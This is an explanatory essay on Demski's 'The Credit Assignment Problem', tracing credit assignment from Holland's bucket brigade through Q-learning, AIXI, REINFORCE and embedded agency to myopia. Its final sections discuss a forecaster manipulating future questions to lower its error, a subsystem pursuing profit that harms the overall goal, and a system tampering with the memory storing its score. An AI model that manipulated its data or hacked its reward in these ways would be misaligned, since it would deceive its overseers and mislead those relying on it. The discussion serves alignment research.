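# Abram Demski's "The Credit Assignment Problem": how an agent inside its world can learn to act

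## Credit assignment and embedded agency before 2019

Abram Demski published the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* on the forum LessWrong in November 2019, when he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of advanced AI. Demski asks how a learner can use feedback on its overall performance to improve its parts, and why this seems so much harder when the learner must act than when it must only predict. He describes the essay's status as "slightly crazy" and calls its second half conjectural. The first half draws on about forty years of AI research, much of it now little read.

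Demski describes credit assignment as the problem of using feedback on how well a task is going to adjust the interacting pieces of a strategy for it, such as rules, employees or the weights of a neural network. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, takes the term from a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and illustrates the problem with chess, where the move just before checkmate is usually not the one that lost the game.

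Reinforcement learning is the study of learning by trial and error. The learner receives feedback as a number called the reward, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions given what it has seen. In Demski's example, a critical action at step 12 leads to a reward at step 32. Suppose a delivery robot recharges its battery at step 12, which lets it complete a long delivery at step 32. It takes 19 other actions in between, and nothing about the reward indicates that recharging was the critical one.

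If the robot's designers can restart it as often as they like, they can run one policy from start to finish, add up the reward, reset everything, run a slightly different policy and keep whichever scored better. This is offline learning. It treats the stretch between resets as an episode, a period whose rewards depend only on actions taken within it, so there is a function from policies to scores that the designers can try to maximise. Online learning happens during a single run, without resets. If the robot changes its policy at step 20, the reward at step 32 arrives under the new policy although the old one earned it, so the designers can't read off a score for either policy.

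### Rules that pay one another

John Holland of the University of Michigan, who invented the genetic algorithm (a search method that breeds new solutions from the better old ones), wanted machines that learn continually in this second way. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) dates Holland's outline of such a machine to 1976 and the first working version, built with Judith Reitman, to 1978. A classifier system is a population of small if-then rules, called "classifiers". When certain messages appear, a rule posts a message of its own or triggers an action. Breeding supplies new rules. The 1978 system recorded every rule it had used since the last reward and adjusted them all when the next reward came.

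In 1980 Holland replaced that list with the bucket brigade, named after a line of firefighters passing water from hand to hand. Each rule has a numerical strength, and rules that match the current messages bid a fraction of it for the right to act. The winners' bids go into a "bucket", which the system divides equally among the rules that won on the previous step. Reward from outside goes to the rule that produced the rewarded action. The system needs to remember only one step back. Forrest and Mitchell (2016), in an article on Holland's legacy, say the purpose is to pass gains to earlier "stage-setting" rules.

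Take a robot with three rules that fire in order, Turn, Approach and Grasp. Each pays 10% of its strength when it fires, and Grasp earns a reward of 10 per round. (Holland's bids also depend on how specific a rule is, which can be left out here.) Grasp's strength stops changing when what it pays equals what it earns:

0.1 × strength of Grasp = 10, so the strength of Grasp is 100.

Grasp therefore passes 10 per round to Approach, which settles at 100 by the same reasoning. Approach in turn passes 10 to Turn, which also settles at 100. The 10 that Turn gives up each round leaves the system. Grefenstette proved that at equilibrium all rules in such a chain have equal strength, however long the chain is. If all three rules start at zero, Turn receives nothing until the third round, and after twenty rounds the strengths of Turn, Approach and Grasp are still only about 32, 61 and 88.

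Suppose we add a rule, Beep, which fires whenever Approach does and makes the robot beep. Grasp still pays 10 to the previous step's winners, but now two rules split it, so each gets 5. Approach falls to a strength of 50, and Beep rises to 50. Turn stays at 100 because Approach and Beep each pay it 5. The robot earns the same as before, but an indispensable rule and a useless one now have equal strength, so the genetic algorithm, which picks parents by strength, will breed from both. With nine rules like Beep, Approach would fall to 10. A newly bred rule with a strength of 60 that makes the robot back away could then easily outbid it.

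Demski calls Beep a parasite, a rule that gains wealth by helping to activate useful rules without contributing anything. Holland's own design allowed such parasites. In Holland and Burks's patent on the method, *Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery* (1987), rules that jointly supply a bidder with messages split its payment equally, and every rule active when the system reaches a goal has the payoff added to its strength. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes the fault as a tragedy of the commons. No rule clearly owns the reward, so a rule can profit by being active when reward arrives even if its action does harm.

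Their remedy was property rights. In their system, Hayek, the highest bidder buys sole control of the world from the previous winner, acts, collects any reward and sells control to the next winner. Trades between programs neither create nor destroy money. Beep loses money under these rules. To get a turn, it must outbid Approach, paying, say, 11 where Approach would pay 10. Because Beep leaves the world unchanged, it can then sell control to Approach for only 10. Hayek learned to solve almost all random stacking puzzles with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most 8. When Baum and Durdanovic instead chose winners by a lottery in which each program's chance was proportional to its bid, a procedure from the classifier literature, the system never got past six blocks.

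Researchers still work on the idea. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) run a bucket brigade among copies of one language model with different instructions, again with a single winner per step. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents restricted to short outputs went from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in its best run, against 51.9% for the same model working alone without the restriction. The mean was 43.9%, below the lone model, so the population plainly learned something from the payments but did not reliably do better than one unrestricted agent.

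The bucket brigade could also misassign credit when there were no parasites. Grefenstette showed this in a small world, which he likens to the end of a game of Othello, where the same finishing move wins 1000 from one position and nothing from another. One lead-in rule always leads to the losing position, while a competing rule leads safely to 300. After 1000 episodes the bad lead-in had a strength of 644 and the safe one 300. The finishing move had gained strength from its wins in the other position, and it passed some back to any rule that led to it. A rule's strength under the bucket brigade predicts what it receives from the next rule, which can differ from the reward at the end of the chain. Grefenstette compared it with a "profit-sharing plan", close to Holland's 1978 method, that waits for the episode to finish and then gives every rule used in it a fraction of the final reward. Under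 that plan the bad lead-in's strength dropped to 4, and the average reward rose from 526 to 628, out of a possible 650.

### Single rules or whole rule sets

Another response was to stop crediting single rules. Smith and Kenneth De Jong, at the University of Pittsburgh, bred entire lists of rules and selected each list by its overall score. The review *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) gives the now-standard names, "Pittsburgh" for this approach and "Michigan" for Holland's. Demski likens Michigan systems to a firm that promotes and fires individual staff, and Pittsburgh systems to customers who choose between whole firms.

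Demski attributes the split to the difficulty of credit assignment, which he has just illustrated with parasites. That is doubtful in the case of the bucket brigade, because Bull dates both Holland's bucket-brigade paper and Smith's Pittsburgh-style work to 1980, too close together for Smith's work to be a reaction to years of disappointment with Holland's. Demski may still be right in the looser sense that credit assignment was hard and people tried different ways around it.

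Grefenstette compared the two on a grid of 288 states that takes eight decisions to cross, with a reward between 0 and 1000 on the far side. His hybrid, RUDI, scored whole rule lists, used profit sharing to choose which rule to apply, and used bucket-brigade strengths to keep rules that fire in sequence together during breeding. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| System | What gets the credit | Average reward |
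|---|---|---|
| RUDI | Rule lists, plus both kinds of single-rule strength | 943 |
| LS-1.5 | Rule lists, plus profit sharing among rules | 791 |
| LS-1.0 | Rule lists only | 724 |
| Profit sharing | Single rules, at the end of each episode | 632 |
| Bucket brigade | Single rules, at every step | 468 |
| Random walk | Nothing | 250 |

Grefenstette warned that the two single-rule results depend on settings nobody yet knew how to tune. Still, the bucket brigade came last among the learners, and it was the only scheme of the five that did not rely on episodes to assign credit. Demski thinks the old debate treated two separate choices as one: whether credit goes to parts or to the whole, and whether learning is online or offline. Profit sharing shows that the choices are separate, since it credits single rules but does so episode by episode.

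### Backpropagation and Q-learning

Two inventions, in Demski's view, made the Michigan–Pittsburgh debate obsolete. Backpropagation is the standard way to train neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through a series of stages, each with adjustable weights, and a loss function measures how bad the output is. Backpropagation works out how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and training then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It does so by the chain rule of calculus. If an early stage *h*₁ feeds a later stage *h*₂, which produces the output *y*, then

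∂*L*/∂*h*₁ = ∂*L*/∂*y* × ∂*y*/∂*h*₂ × ∂*h*₂/∂*h*₁.

Backpropagation passes credit backwards, as the bucket brigade does, but at each link it multiplies the credit by how strongly the later stage responds to the earlier one. A part like Beep, which is active but has no effect on the output, has a factor of zero and so gets no credit. Demski therefore calls backpropagation essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do.

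The method assumes a differentiable loss and a known, smooth link between each weight and that loss. Networks are built to meet these conditions internally. But how the robot's recharging at step 12 affects its delivery at step 32 also depends on streets, doors and customers, for which nobody can supply derivatives.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, deals with the delay. The learner keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* of the world and every action *a*, an estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking *a* in *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. After each action the learner sees a reward *r* and a new state *s*′, and moves the old entry a fraction α of the way towards a better-informed estimate:

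*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. With repetition, value seeps back from the reward to whatever made it possible. If γ is 0.99 and the delivery is worth 10, recharging at step 12 ends up with a value of 10 × 0.99²⁰, about 8.2. No episode boundary is needed and the updates happen as the learner goes along. The entries are predictions, a fact that bears on Demski's claim that learning to act needs a model.

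Q-learning closely resembles Holland's bucket brigade, which Forrest and Mitchell see as a forerunner of temporal-difference methods, the group to which Q-learning belongs. The main difference, which Grefenstette noticed in 1988, is that temporal-difference methods rated states while the bucket brigade rated rules. He thought this an advantage for the bucket brigade, because there are usually too many states to list. But his own Othello example suggests a drawback of rating rules. A table with separate entries for the finishing move in the winning position and in the losing one would not have given too much credit to the bad move that led to the losing position.

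He was right about the number of states, though. The guarantees for this form of Q-learning require the learner to try every action in every state repeatedly, and a learner that is part of a large, changing world may never be in the same state twice. Baum and Durdanovic rejected Q-learning for their stacking puzzles solely because there were too many states. Demski notes that this form of Q-learning also assumes the learner can fully observe the state.

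Holland's classifier systems also changed. Bull describes how Stewart Wilson first added a discount factor to the bucket brigade and then, in 1995, stopped judging rules by their accumulated wealth. In his system XCS, a rule's fitness depends only on how accurately it predicts the reward it will get. Interest in classifier systems, which had waned, picked up again.

### AIXI and the agent inside its world

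These methods all have practical limits. Theorists have also asked what a learner would do with unlimited computing power, and the best-known answer is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter worked out in the 2000s. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI discards any program that contradicts what it has seen so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining weights, assuming it will choose its later actions in the same way.

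Much of what theorists can prove about such a learner depends on the "grain of truth" assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. If the world is a program of 1,000 bits, that program starts with a weight of 2^−1000, which is tiny but not zero. AIXI's predictions can therefore be worse than the true program's by a total of at most 1,000 bits of surprise over its whole life.

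Without the grain-of-truth assumption, there is no such limit, and a learner can go wrong even in toy cases. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or that it lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A surplus of 20 heads or 20 tails is ordinary in 400 tosses, and it leaves the learner with odds of more than 3,000 to 1 on a false hypothesis. Later tosses will make it just as confident in the other one. Demski says he largely leaves Bayesian models out of his essay because he does not want to assume a grain of truth.

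*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems that Demski wrote with his MIRI colleague Scott Garrabrant, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. It exchanges actions and observations with its environment through fixed channels, and it is larger than anything it reasons about. It considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include any world that contains it. If AIXI were placed inside its world, it would therefore lack a "grain of truth", meaning that none of its hypotheses would be the true environment.

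An embedded agent like Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else. The survey sorts the resulting difficulties into four areas, which Demski and Garrabrant regard as views of a single problem. Decision theory concerns what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world and the alternatives never happen. Embedded world-models concerns reasoning well with models small enough to fit inside the agent, none of which is exactly true. Robust delegation is the problem of producing a more capable successor, perhaps an improved version of the agent itself, that will stay faithful to the original goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of remaining one agent, without parts working against each other or the whole.

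Credit assignment belongs to this last area. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world, needs money to do it, and sets up a part of itself devoted to making money. That part may propose plans that look merely lucrative but would wreck the world for further profit. Measured by the money it brings in, the part is doing very well, as Beep was. Emmy has to decide which of her parts to strengthen, rewrite or remove, and whatever makes that decision is also one of her parts. Her evidence is how her life as a whole is going, and she gets no resets. AIXI doesn't face this problem, because only its weights on hypotheses change and the procedure that acts on them stays fixed.

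## The argument that learning to act needs a model, November 2019

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski defines credit assignment as the problem of using feedback on how well a task is going to adjust a strategy made of interacting pieces. By this definition, a firm deciding whom to promote also faces the problem. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually mean something narrower. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as associating actions with their long-term consequences.

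The firm is also his example of how a model helps. If profits fall, the managers can't tell from the figure alone what to change, but they can use their knowledge of the business to find the cause. They can split the fall into lower sales and higher costs, trace the lower sales to poor quality, and trace the poor quality to one stage of the production line. If a recession caused the whole fall, they may be right to change nothing. Demski uses "model" for any knowledge or assumption, learned or built in, about which rewards go with which actions.

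Models can be wrong, so Demski wants to assume as little about the world as he can, even less than AIXI does. The obvious way to do that is to learn without a model, and many practical methods are already called "model-free". Demski examines several of them to see whether any actually learns without one.

### Episodes and a search through every policy

A model-free method learns which actions to take without learning to predict their effects. Researchers often train such a learner in a simulator, where it can run the same policy thousands of times. Demski calls this "100% cheating", because the simulator is a good model of the environment. That seems a little unfair when the learner plays Atari games, because the simulated game is the real task, not a model of it. The simulator's advantage there is that the learner can restart the game, and a robot on a test track would have the same advantage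 if engineers carried it back to the start each time.

Restarts divide experience into episodes. The learner can then credit every action in an episode with the episode's total reward, without working out how much each action contributed. Demski counts the episode boundary as a model because using one means making a strong assumption, that nothing done before the boundary affects rewards after it. This is true for a game of chess but false for the delivery robot. If the robot ends the day with a flat battery, the next day's deliveries suffer, and a learner that treats each day as an episode will never learn to plug itself in at night. Training by whole episodes is still common. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes rewarding the final outcome of reasoning that can run to more than 30,000 tokens (pieces of words), where it is still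 hard to identify which actions were responsible.

Demski then looked for a model-free counterpart to AIXI and found a candidate in Glasmachers and Schmidhuber's *Optimal Direct Policy Search* (ODPS). While AIXI searches through programs that might be producing the world, ODPS searches through programs that might be good policies, without predicting the world.

ODPS puts all programs in a numbered list and works in rounds. In round *n* it runs the first *N* programs as policies for *E* episodes each, with a time limit on computing actions. It then uses the policy with the highest average score for *X* more episodes. *N*, *E*, *X* and the time limit all grow from round to round, at different rates. *E* has to outgrow *N*, or some bad policy would get the highest score by luck as more policies are tested. *X* has to outgrow *N* × *E*, so that the share of the learner's time spent on testing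 shrinks towards zero. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber proved that the average score then converges to the best that computable policies can achieve.

They tried a cut-down version on a grid of 48 positions, where the agent saw one bit of information per step and 30% of its moves went the wrong way. The best policy was number 128 on the list, so the search first included it in round 13. In that round ODPS tried 130 policies for about 35 episodes each, guided only by their scores.

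Demski calls the algorithm "incredibly dumb" compared with AIXI. He describes it as dividing the agent's life into longer and longer episodes, which works only in an ergodic environment, one that keeps returning to the same situations whatever the agent does. The algorithm Glasmachers and Schmidhuber propose, ODPS, is slightly different. It averages over more episodes without lengthening them, and their proof covers only tasks that end by themselves, a condition they equate with ergodicity. But Demski's objection still applies. If the robot falls down a staircase while testing policy 40, policy 41 has to start from the bottom of the stairs, and ODPS cannot account for that.

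At this stage Demski thought a learner needed either a built-in assumption that matches rewards to actions, such as episodes or ergodicity, or a separately learned model.

### A learner that undoes its changes

Demski found a better attempt in an older paper, Schmidhuber's *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), which did away with resets on the grounds that "life is one-way". Schmidhuber's system picks its instructions at random, according to adjustable probabilities. Some instructions change those probabilities, which affects how the system later behaves and modifies itself. Another instruction ends a series of changes and allows them to be evaluated, so the policy influences how long the system waits before evaluating them.

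The rule for judging is fixed. Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to step *t*. For a bout of changes that began after step *s*, the system computes the average reward per step since then,

[*R*(*t*) − *R*(*s*)] / (*t* − *s*),

and compares it with the same average for the previous bout still in force. If there is no previous bout, it uses the average over its whole life, which is the only comparison Demski mentions. Unless the newer average is higher, the system restores the old probabilities. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, later called this the success-story algorithm. Demski imagines a person who lived by it: after a rough period they would get amnesia, back to a point before the trouble began.

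The system did learn. In a maze where it could sense little more than the walls next to it, the average trip to the goal took 12,637 steps with self-modification off. With self-modification on, trips took about 80 steps by the end of a billion-step run. Demski regards this as progress on credit assignment because the method needs neither episodes nor ergodicity. In his view, it needs only a world that rewards good policies reliably enough for them to survive their own evaluation.

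He also gives a case where it fails. Take any environment and subtract the step number from each reward. The subtraction is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the best. Suppose the reward would otherwise be zero. Over steps 1 to 100 the agent averages

−(1 + 2 + … + 100) / 100 = −50.5,

while over the last ten steps it averages −95.5. A harmless change made after step 90 therefore looks like a disaster. If the change is a good one that adds 10 per step, the last ten steps average −85.5 against −49.5 for the whole life, and Schmidhuber's rule undoes it anyway.

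The exact rule gives a general result. Suppose the agent's first change comes after step *s* and adds a fixed *b* per step. At step *t* the system keeps it only if

*b* − (*s* + *t* + 1)/2 > *b*(*t* − *s*)/*t* − (*t* + 1)/2,

which simplifies to *t* < 2*b*. A gain of 10 per step fails every check from step 20 onwards, no matter when the agent made the change. Later changes get a similar deadline, 2*b* steps after the start of the previous surviving one. If rewards rise by one each step instead, the mistake runs the other way: the rule keeps a first change that costs *c* per step, provided it first checks after step 2*c*.

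Schmidhuber had seen part of the difficulty. He wrote that the system cannot know whether a change in its rewards comes from outside or from its own earlier actions, and that without prior knowledge it can only keep whatever has worked best overall. He also said that his method needs an environment with regularities, but a steady decline is a very simple regularity. Demski says AIXI would have no problem with it, presumably because a short program can reproduce the countdown. Such a decline could easily happen in practice. If the robot's motors wear out, its deliveries fall every month whatever it does, and under this rule it would throw away one improvement after another. To avoid this, it needs some idea of how well it would have done without the change.

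### The critic and the case of REINFORCE

Actor-critic methods provide an estimate to compare against. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate *V*(*s*) of the total future reward from situation *s*, discounted by γ as in Q-learning. When an action brings a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, the learner computes

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

which is how much better things look than they did before. A positive δ makes the action more likely in future. Suppose the critic rates the robot's prospects at 3 with a low battery and at 8 with a full one. Recharging at step 12 brings no reward, but with γ at 0.99 it gives a δ of 7.92 − 3 = 4.92. The actor can learn from that at once, twenty steps before the delivery.

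This needs no episodes. Researchers call it model-free because no part of it learns to predict what the agent will observe. Demski points out that the critic still learns to predict future reward, and so has a "model flavor". Every method he had looked at so far either relied on a built-in assumption about rewards or learned to make predictions.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that REINFORCE does neither. REINFORCE is the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters θ in whatever direction raises expected reward. After taking action *a* in situation *s* and collecting a total reward *G*, the learner makes the update

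θ ← θ + α *G* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gave the action, α sets the size of the step, and ∇ log π is the direction that would make the action more probable. The bigger the reward, the more the learner raises the probability of the action it just took. Shah said that a critic only reduces the amount of experience the learner needs.

Take two actions that pay 100 and 90, and a policy that currently picks each half the time. The policy stores a number for each action, called its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. For the first action's logit, ∇ log π is +½ when the learner takes the first action and −½ when it takes the second. Leaving out α, the possible updates to that logit are

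100 × ½ = +50 and 90 × (−½) = −45.

So taking the worse action makes the learner more likely to take it again. But the two updates average +2.5, which is the true gradient, ½ × ½ × (100 − 90), the rate at which expected reward rises with this logit. The learner improves on average without any information about whether 90 is a good score. Demski compares this to paying a CEO a fraction of each quarter's earnings without knowing whether the CEO deserves the bonus.

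If a critic predicts the average reward, 95, and the learner subtracts that prediction from each reward before updating, the updates become 5 × ½ and (−5) × (−½), both exactly 2.5. Without the critic, single updates land 47.5 above or below the true gradient, and the learner needs about 360 tries before the typical error in their average falls to 2.5. Even a bad prediction doesn't change the average update. Subtracting 200, for example, gives updates of −50 and +55, which still average 2.5. However, if an actor uses the critic's forecasts in place of later rewards, as in the formula for δ, the critic's errors do affect its average update. In this example, prediction greatly reduces the number of tries needed, but the learner would still learn without it.

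Demski first replied that REINFORCE does have a model, which is the episode. *G* is the reward up to the end of the episode, and he quoted Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, where they write that the method is well defined only when there are episodes. He wrote that if you stretch the episode to infinity, the learner never learns. Shah then suggested a version without episodes, in which the learner updates all its earlier actions whenever a reward arrives, giving less weight to older actions. He expected this to work somewhat, though he said he didn't know much of the theory. Demski answered that the shrinking weights were again a fixed model, and a crude one, in which actions matter most to the rewards that come soon after them.

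The robot example shows what is wrong with that answer. Suppose the weight shrinks by 1% per step and a delivery at step 32 earns 10. At step 31 the robot chose at random between two equally good corridors. That choice gets a weight of 0.99, while recharging at step 12 gets 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so after a single delivery the irrelevant action gets more credit. Over many deliveries, though, the robot takes each corridor about half the time. Taking the left one raises its logit by 4.95 and taking the right one lowers it by 4.95, so the changes cancel out. The updates for recharging don't cancel, because its logit goes up by about 4.1 when the robot recharges and delivers, but when the robot skips recharging there is no delivery and so no update.

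Demski came to agree in the same thread. He reasoned that if the learner wrongly punishes an action on some occasions, it should wrongly reward it on others, so the mistakes average out. He now thought it better to treat the weights as a measure of how much the learner cares about distant rewards than as a belief about what causes what. He added that REINFORCE might still depend on something like ergodicity, but that it seemed "a plausible counterexample".

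### Rerunning the world without one part

Another commenter proposed Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Each member gets the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. In the example from Holland's bucket brigade, the rules Turn, Approach and Grasp earn 10 if all three fire and nothing otherwise, so each gets 10/3, and Beep, the parasite, gets zero. The commenter also described a simpler variant, in which you rerun the group's decision without one member and reward that member by how much the result gets worse.

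Demski replied that an online learner can't rerun anything, so it needs a model to know what would have happened without Beep. He distinguished the problem of dividing up credit in detail, which backpropagation solves for neural networks, from the problem of having any credit to divide, which the loss function solves. A commenter also raised a different difficulty with removing parts. A person would die without blood but wouldn't necessarily benefit from more of it. Making small changes to each part's influence would give the right answer, and the commenter joked that measuring the effects of those changes amounts to gradient descent.

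Demski's reply is convincing for an event that happens once. When a situation recurs, random variation can substitute for rerunning it. Suppose each of the four rules fires with probability ½ in every round. Rounds with Grasp earn 2.5 on average, and rounds without it earn nothing. Rounds earn 1.25 on average whether or not Beep fires. If every rule runs REINFORCE on its own logit, using only the shared reward, Grasp's logit will rise and Beep's will stay the same on average. People have trained neural networks this way. Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues describe it as an early strategy for training without backpropagation, in which each node acts as a separate agent and learns by REINFORCE from a single global reward.

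### Does the world have to repeat itself?

Demski later revised the essay to take account of his exchange with Shah. In the section on policy gradients he responds to comments on "the original version", so that section can't have been in the text of November 2019. The same is true of a bracketed remark further on, where he says that policy gradients ease the difficulties of learning to act but add noise and apparently require an ergodicity assumption. He probably also added a passing mention of "InfraBayes" later, since the early comments still use the term "quasi-Bayesian" for agents. He kept the heading "Model-Free Learning Requires Models". The essay is the fifth post in his sequence *Partial Agency* (2019). He wrote afterwards that he had rushed the introductory material to get to his main point, and that a better version would have said more about credit assignment algorithms.

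In the revised text, Demski suspects that policy gradients rely on ergodicity as much as ODPS does, because the noise cancels only if the learner gets into the same situation over and over. He grants that the real world may be ergodic, but says it would reach heat death before the averages settled. He is unsure, because the explanations he had found didn't derive the method in its most general setting. He still wanted an "AIXI of model-free learning", a goal that researchers took up in 2026.

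Jonathan Baxter and Peter Bartlett had already published a more general derivation in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001). They analysed a learner very close to Shah's version, which learns in one unbroken run and credits past actions with geometrically shrinking weights. They proved that, for a fixed policy, the learner's estimate of the gradient converges, and that the limit approaches the true gradient of long-run average reward as the weights shrink more slowly. Their proof assumes ergodicity, meaning that under each policy the world settles into a single long-run pattern of states, wherever it started. For the approximation to be good, the weights also have to extend back over a longer time than the world takes to settle into that pattern, and the further back they extend, the noisier the estimate. So Demski was right about this theorem, which doesn't need episodes but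 still assumes ergodicity.

His point about heat death is weaker. Only the part of the universe that affects the learner's observations and rewards has to repeat itself. A delivery robot, for example, is back at its depot every morning. In the ODPS experiment, the best policy depended only on the last three bits the agent had seen, so there were only eight situations to distinguish, and the agent met them constantly. Ergodicity is also a condition the world has to meet for the learner to succeed, not a part of REINFORCE in the way a critic or a simulator would be. Every learner faces some such condition. Schmidhuber observed in his 1994 paper that one can always construct an environment in which past experience is useless.

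Ergodicity does rule out anything that can't be undone, and a model has a real advantage in those cases. A robot that learns by policy gradients has to fall down the staircase, probably many times, before it learns from the averages to avoid the edge, and the first fall may destroy it. A robot that learns to predict could learn about the danger by watching a parcel go over the edge and break. REINFORCE would learn nothing from the same sight if no reward came with it.

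## The gradient gap, protected beliefs and partial agency

Demski opens *The Credit Assignment Problem* by saying that it is "eventually about partial agency", an idea from two of his earlier posts. The first, *Partial Agency*, came out in September 2019, and the sequence is named after it.

Partial agency means optimising through some channels of influence while ignoring others. If the delivery robot's map shows a door where there is a wall, we want the robot to correct the map, although knocking a hole in the wall would remove the mismatch just as well. An agent with full agency would use every channel it had. Demski had long assumed that all agents tend towards full agency, since an agent that ignores a useful channel should lose to one that uses it. So he was puzzled that partial agency is so common.

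### Why a predictor leaves its questions alone

His main example is supervised learning, in which a system learns from questions with known answers. Suppose a forecaster answers one question today and one tomorrow, and exaggerating today's answer by an amount *m* makes tomorrow's question easier, perhaps because people act on the forecast. Let today's error be *m*² and tomorrow's (1 − *m*)². With *m* = 0 the total error is 1. Exaggerating by ½ would halve it:

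(½)² + (1 − ½)² = ½.

Ordinary training doesn't find this solution. After today's answer, it adjusts the forecaster to lower *m*², which pushes *m* towards 0. After tomorrow's answer, it adjusts whatever produced that answer and treats the question as fixed. The exaggeration played no part in answering tomorrow's question, so *m* gets no credit for making that question easy. A reinforcement learner could credit *m*, because it traces rewards back to earlier actions.

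If the same weights in a network happened to produce both today's exaggeration and tomorrow's answer to the easy question, training could strengthen the exaggeration. Demski thinks this would be fragile, because other parts of the network can also answer the easy question and get credit without having taken the loss that made it easy. He calls these parts parasites, like the useless rules in Holland's bucket brigade.

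Rohin Shah suggested in the comments that all this follows from treating training examples as independent of one another. Demski came to disagree, because Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction inside AIXI, makes no such assumption and still doesn't learn to manipulate its data. Take a manipulating hypothesis with 99% of the weight and a parasite with 1%. On the first question of each pair, the manipulator gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 and the parasite gives it 0.8. The manipulator's influence makes the second question easy, and both give the true answer 0.9. Only the first question changes the odds between them, so after ten pairs the odds on the manipulator have fallen from 99 to 1 to

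99 × (0.5 / 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.9 to 1.

It now has less than half the weight and will soon have too little to make anything easy. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose notion of "myopia" had prompted the post, objected that programs close to full agency may be simpler and so start with more weight. Demski accepted this but replied that manipulators would still lose in the long run.

The argument covers only cases where a system sacrifices one answer for the sake of a later one. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that a trained system might still tamper with the computer memory that holds its current score, and Demski agreed. Self-fulfilling prophecies are also possible. If a trusted forecaster causes a bank run by predicting it, the forecaster scores well on that same question.

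Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the idea on a learner that predicts two random numbers, both averaging zero. If the learner ignores its influence on later numbers, its best prediction is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step. Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never did this, as Demski's argument implies.

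In a second test, an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current reward counted. A myopic agent should then defect, but Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. The learner had no record of its previous move and usually repeated it, so cooperation mostly earned 0 and defection mostly earned −½, which made cooperation look better. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore isn't enough to make a learner myopic.

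### Weights on future rewards

In October 2019 Demski tried to define myopia more exactly. He wrote *f*ₙ(*i*) for the weight an agent gives reward number *i* when making decision number *n*. Under "absolute" myopia, *f*ₙ(*i*) is 1 when *i* = *n* and 0 otherwise. Under exponential discounting it is *c*^(*i*−*n*), with *c* below 1, and under a simple form of hyperbolic discounting it is 1/(1 + *i* − *n*). He proposed calling an agent myopic if its weights are inconsistent over time, meaning that *f*ₙ(*i*) depends on *n* as well as *i*.

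Taken literally, this test would make exponential discounting myopic, since *c*^(*i*−*n*) depends on *n*, yet Demski treats it as consistent. The test needs to allow a separate scale for each decision:

*f*ₙ(*i*) = αₙ *g*(*i*) for all *i* ≥ *n*, with αₙ > 0.

Multiplying all of a decision's weights by the same number doesn't change which action is best. Exponential discounting therefore passes, because its weights are the product of αₙ = *c*^(−*n*) and *g*(*i*) = *c*^*i*. Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) had already proved that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when its weights have the form αₙ*g*(*i*).

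They give the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but change their minds when the $100 is available at once. The hyperbolic weights above produce this reversal. Thirty days ahead, the two sums are worth 100/31 ≈ 3.2 and 110/32 ≈ 3.4, but on the day the $100 is due they are worth 100 and 55. Lattimore and Hutter show that inconsistency can leave an agent with nothing. They describe an agent that values only the current reward and the next one, and can collect a prize that grows slightly with each step of waiting. At every step it plans to take the prize at the next step, so it waits forever.

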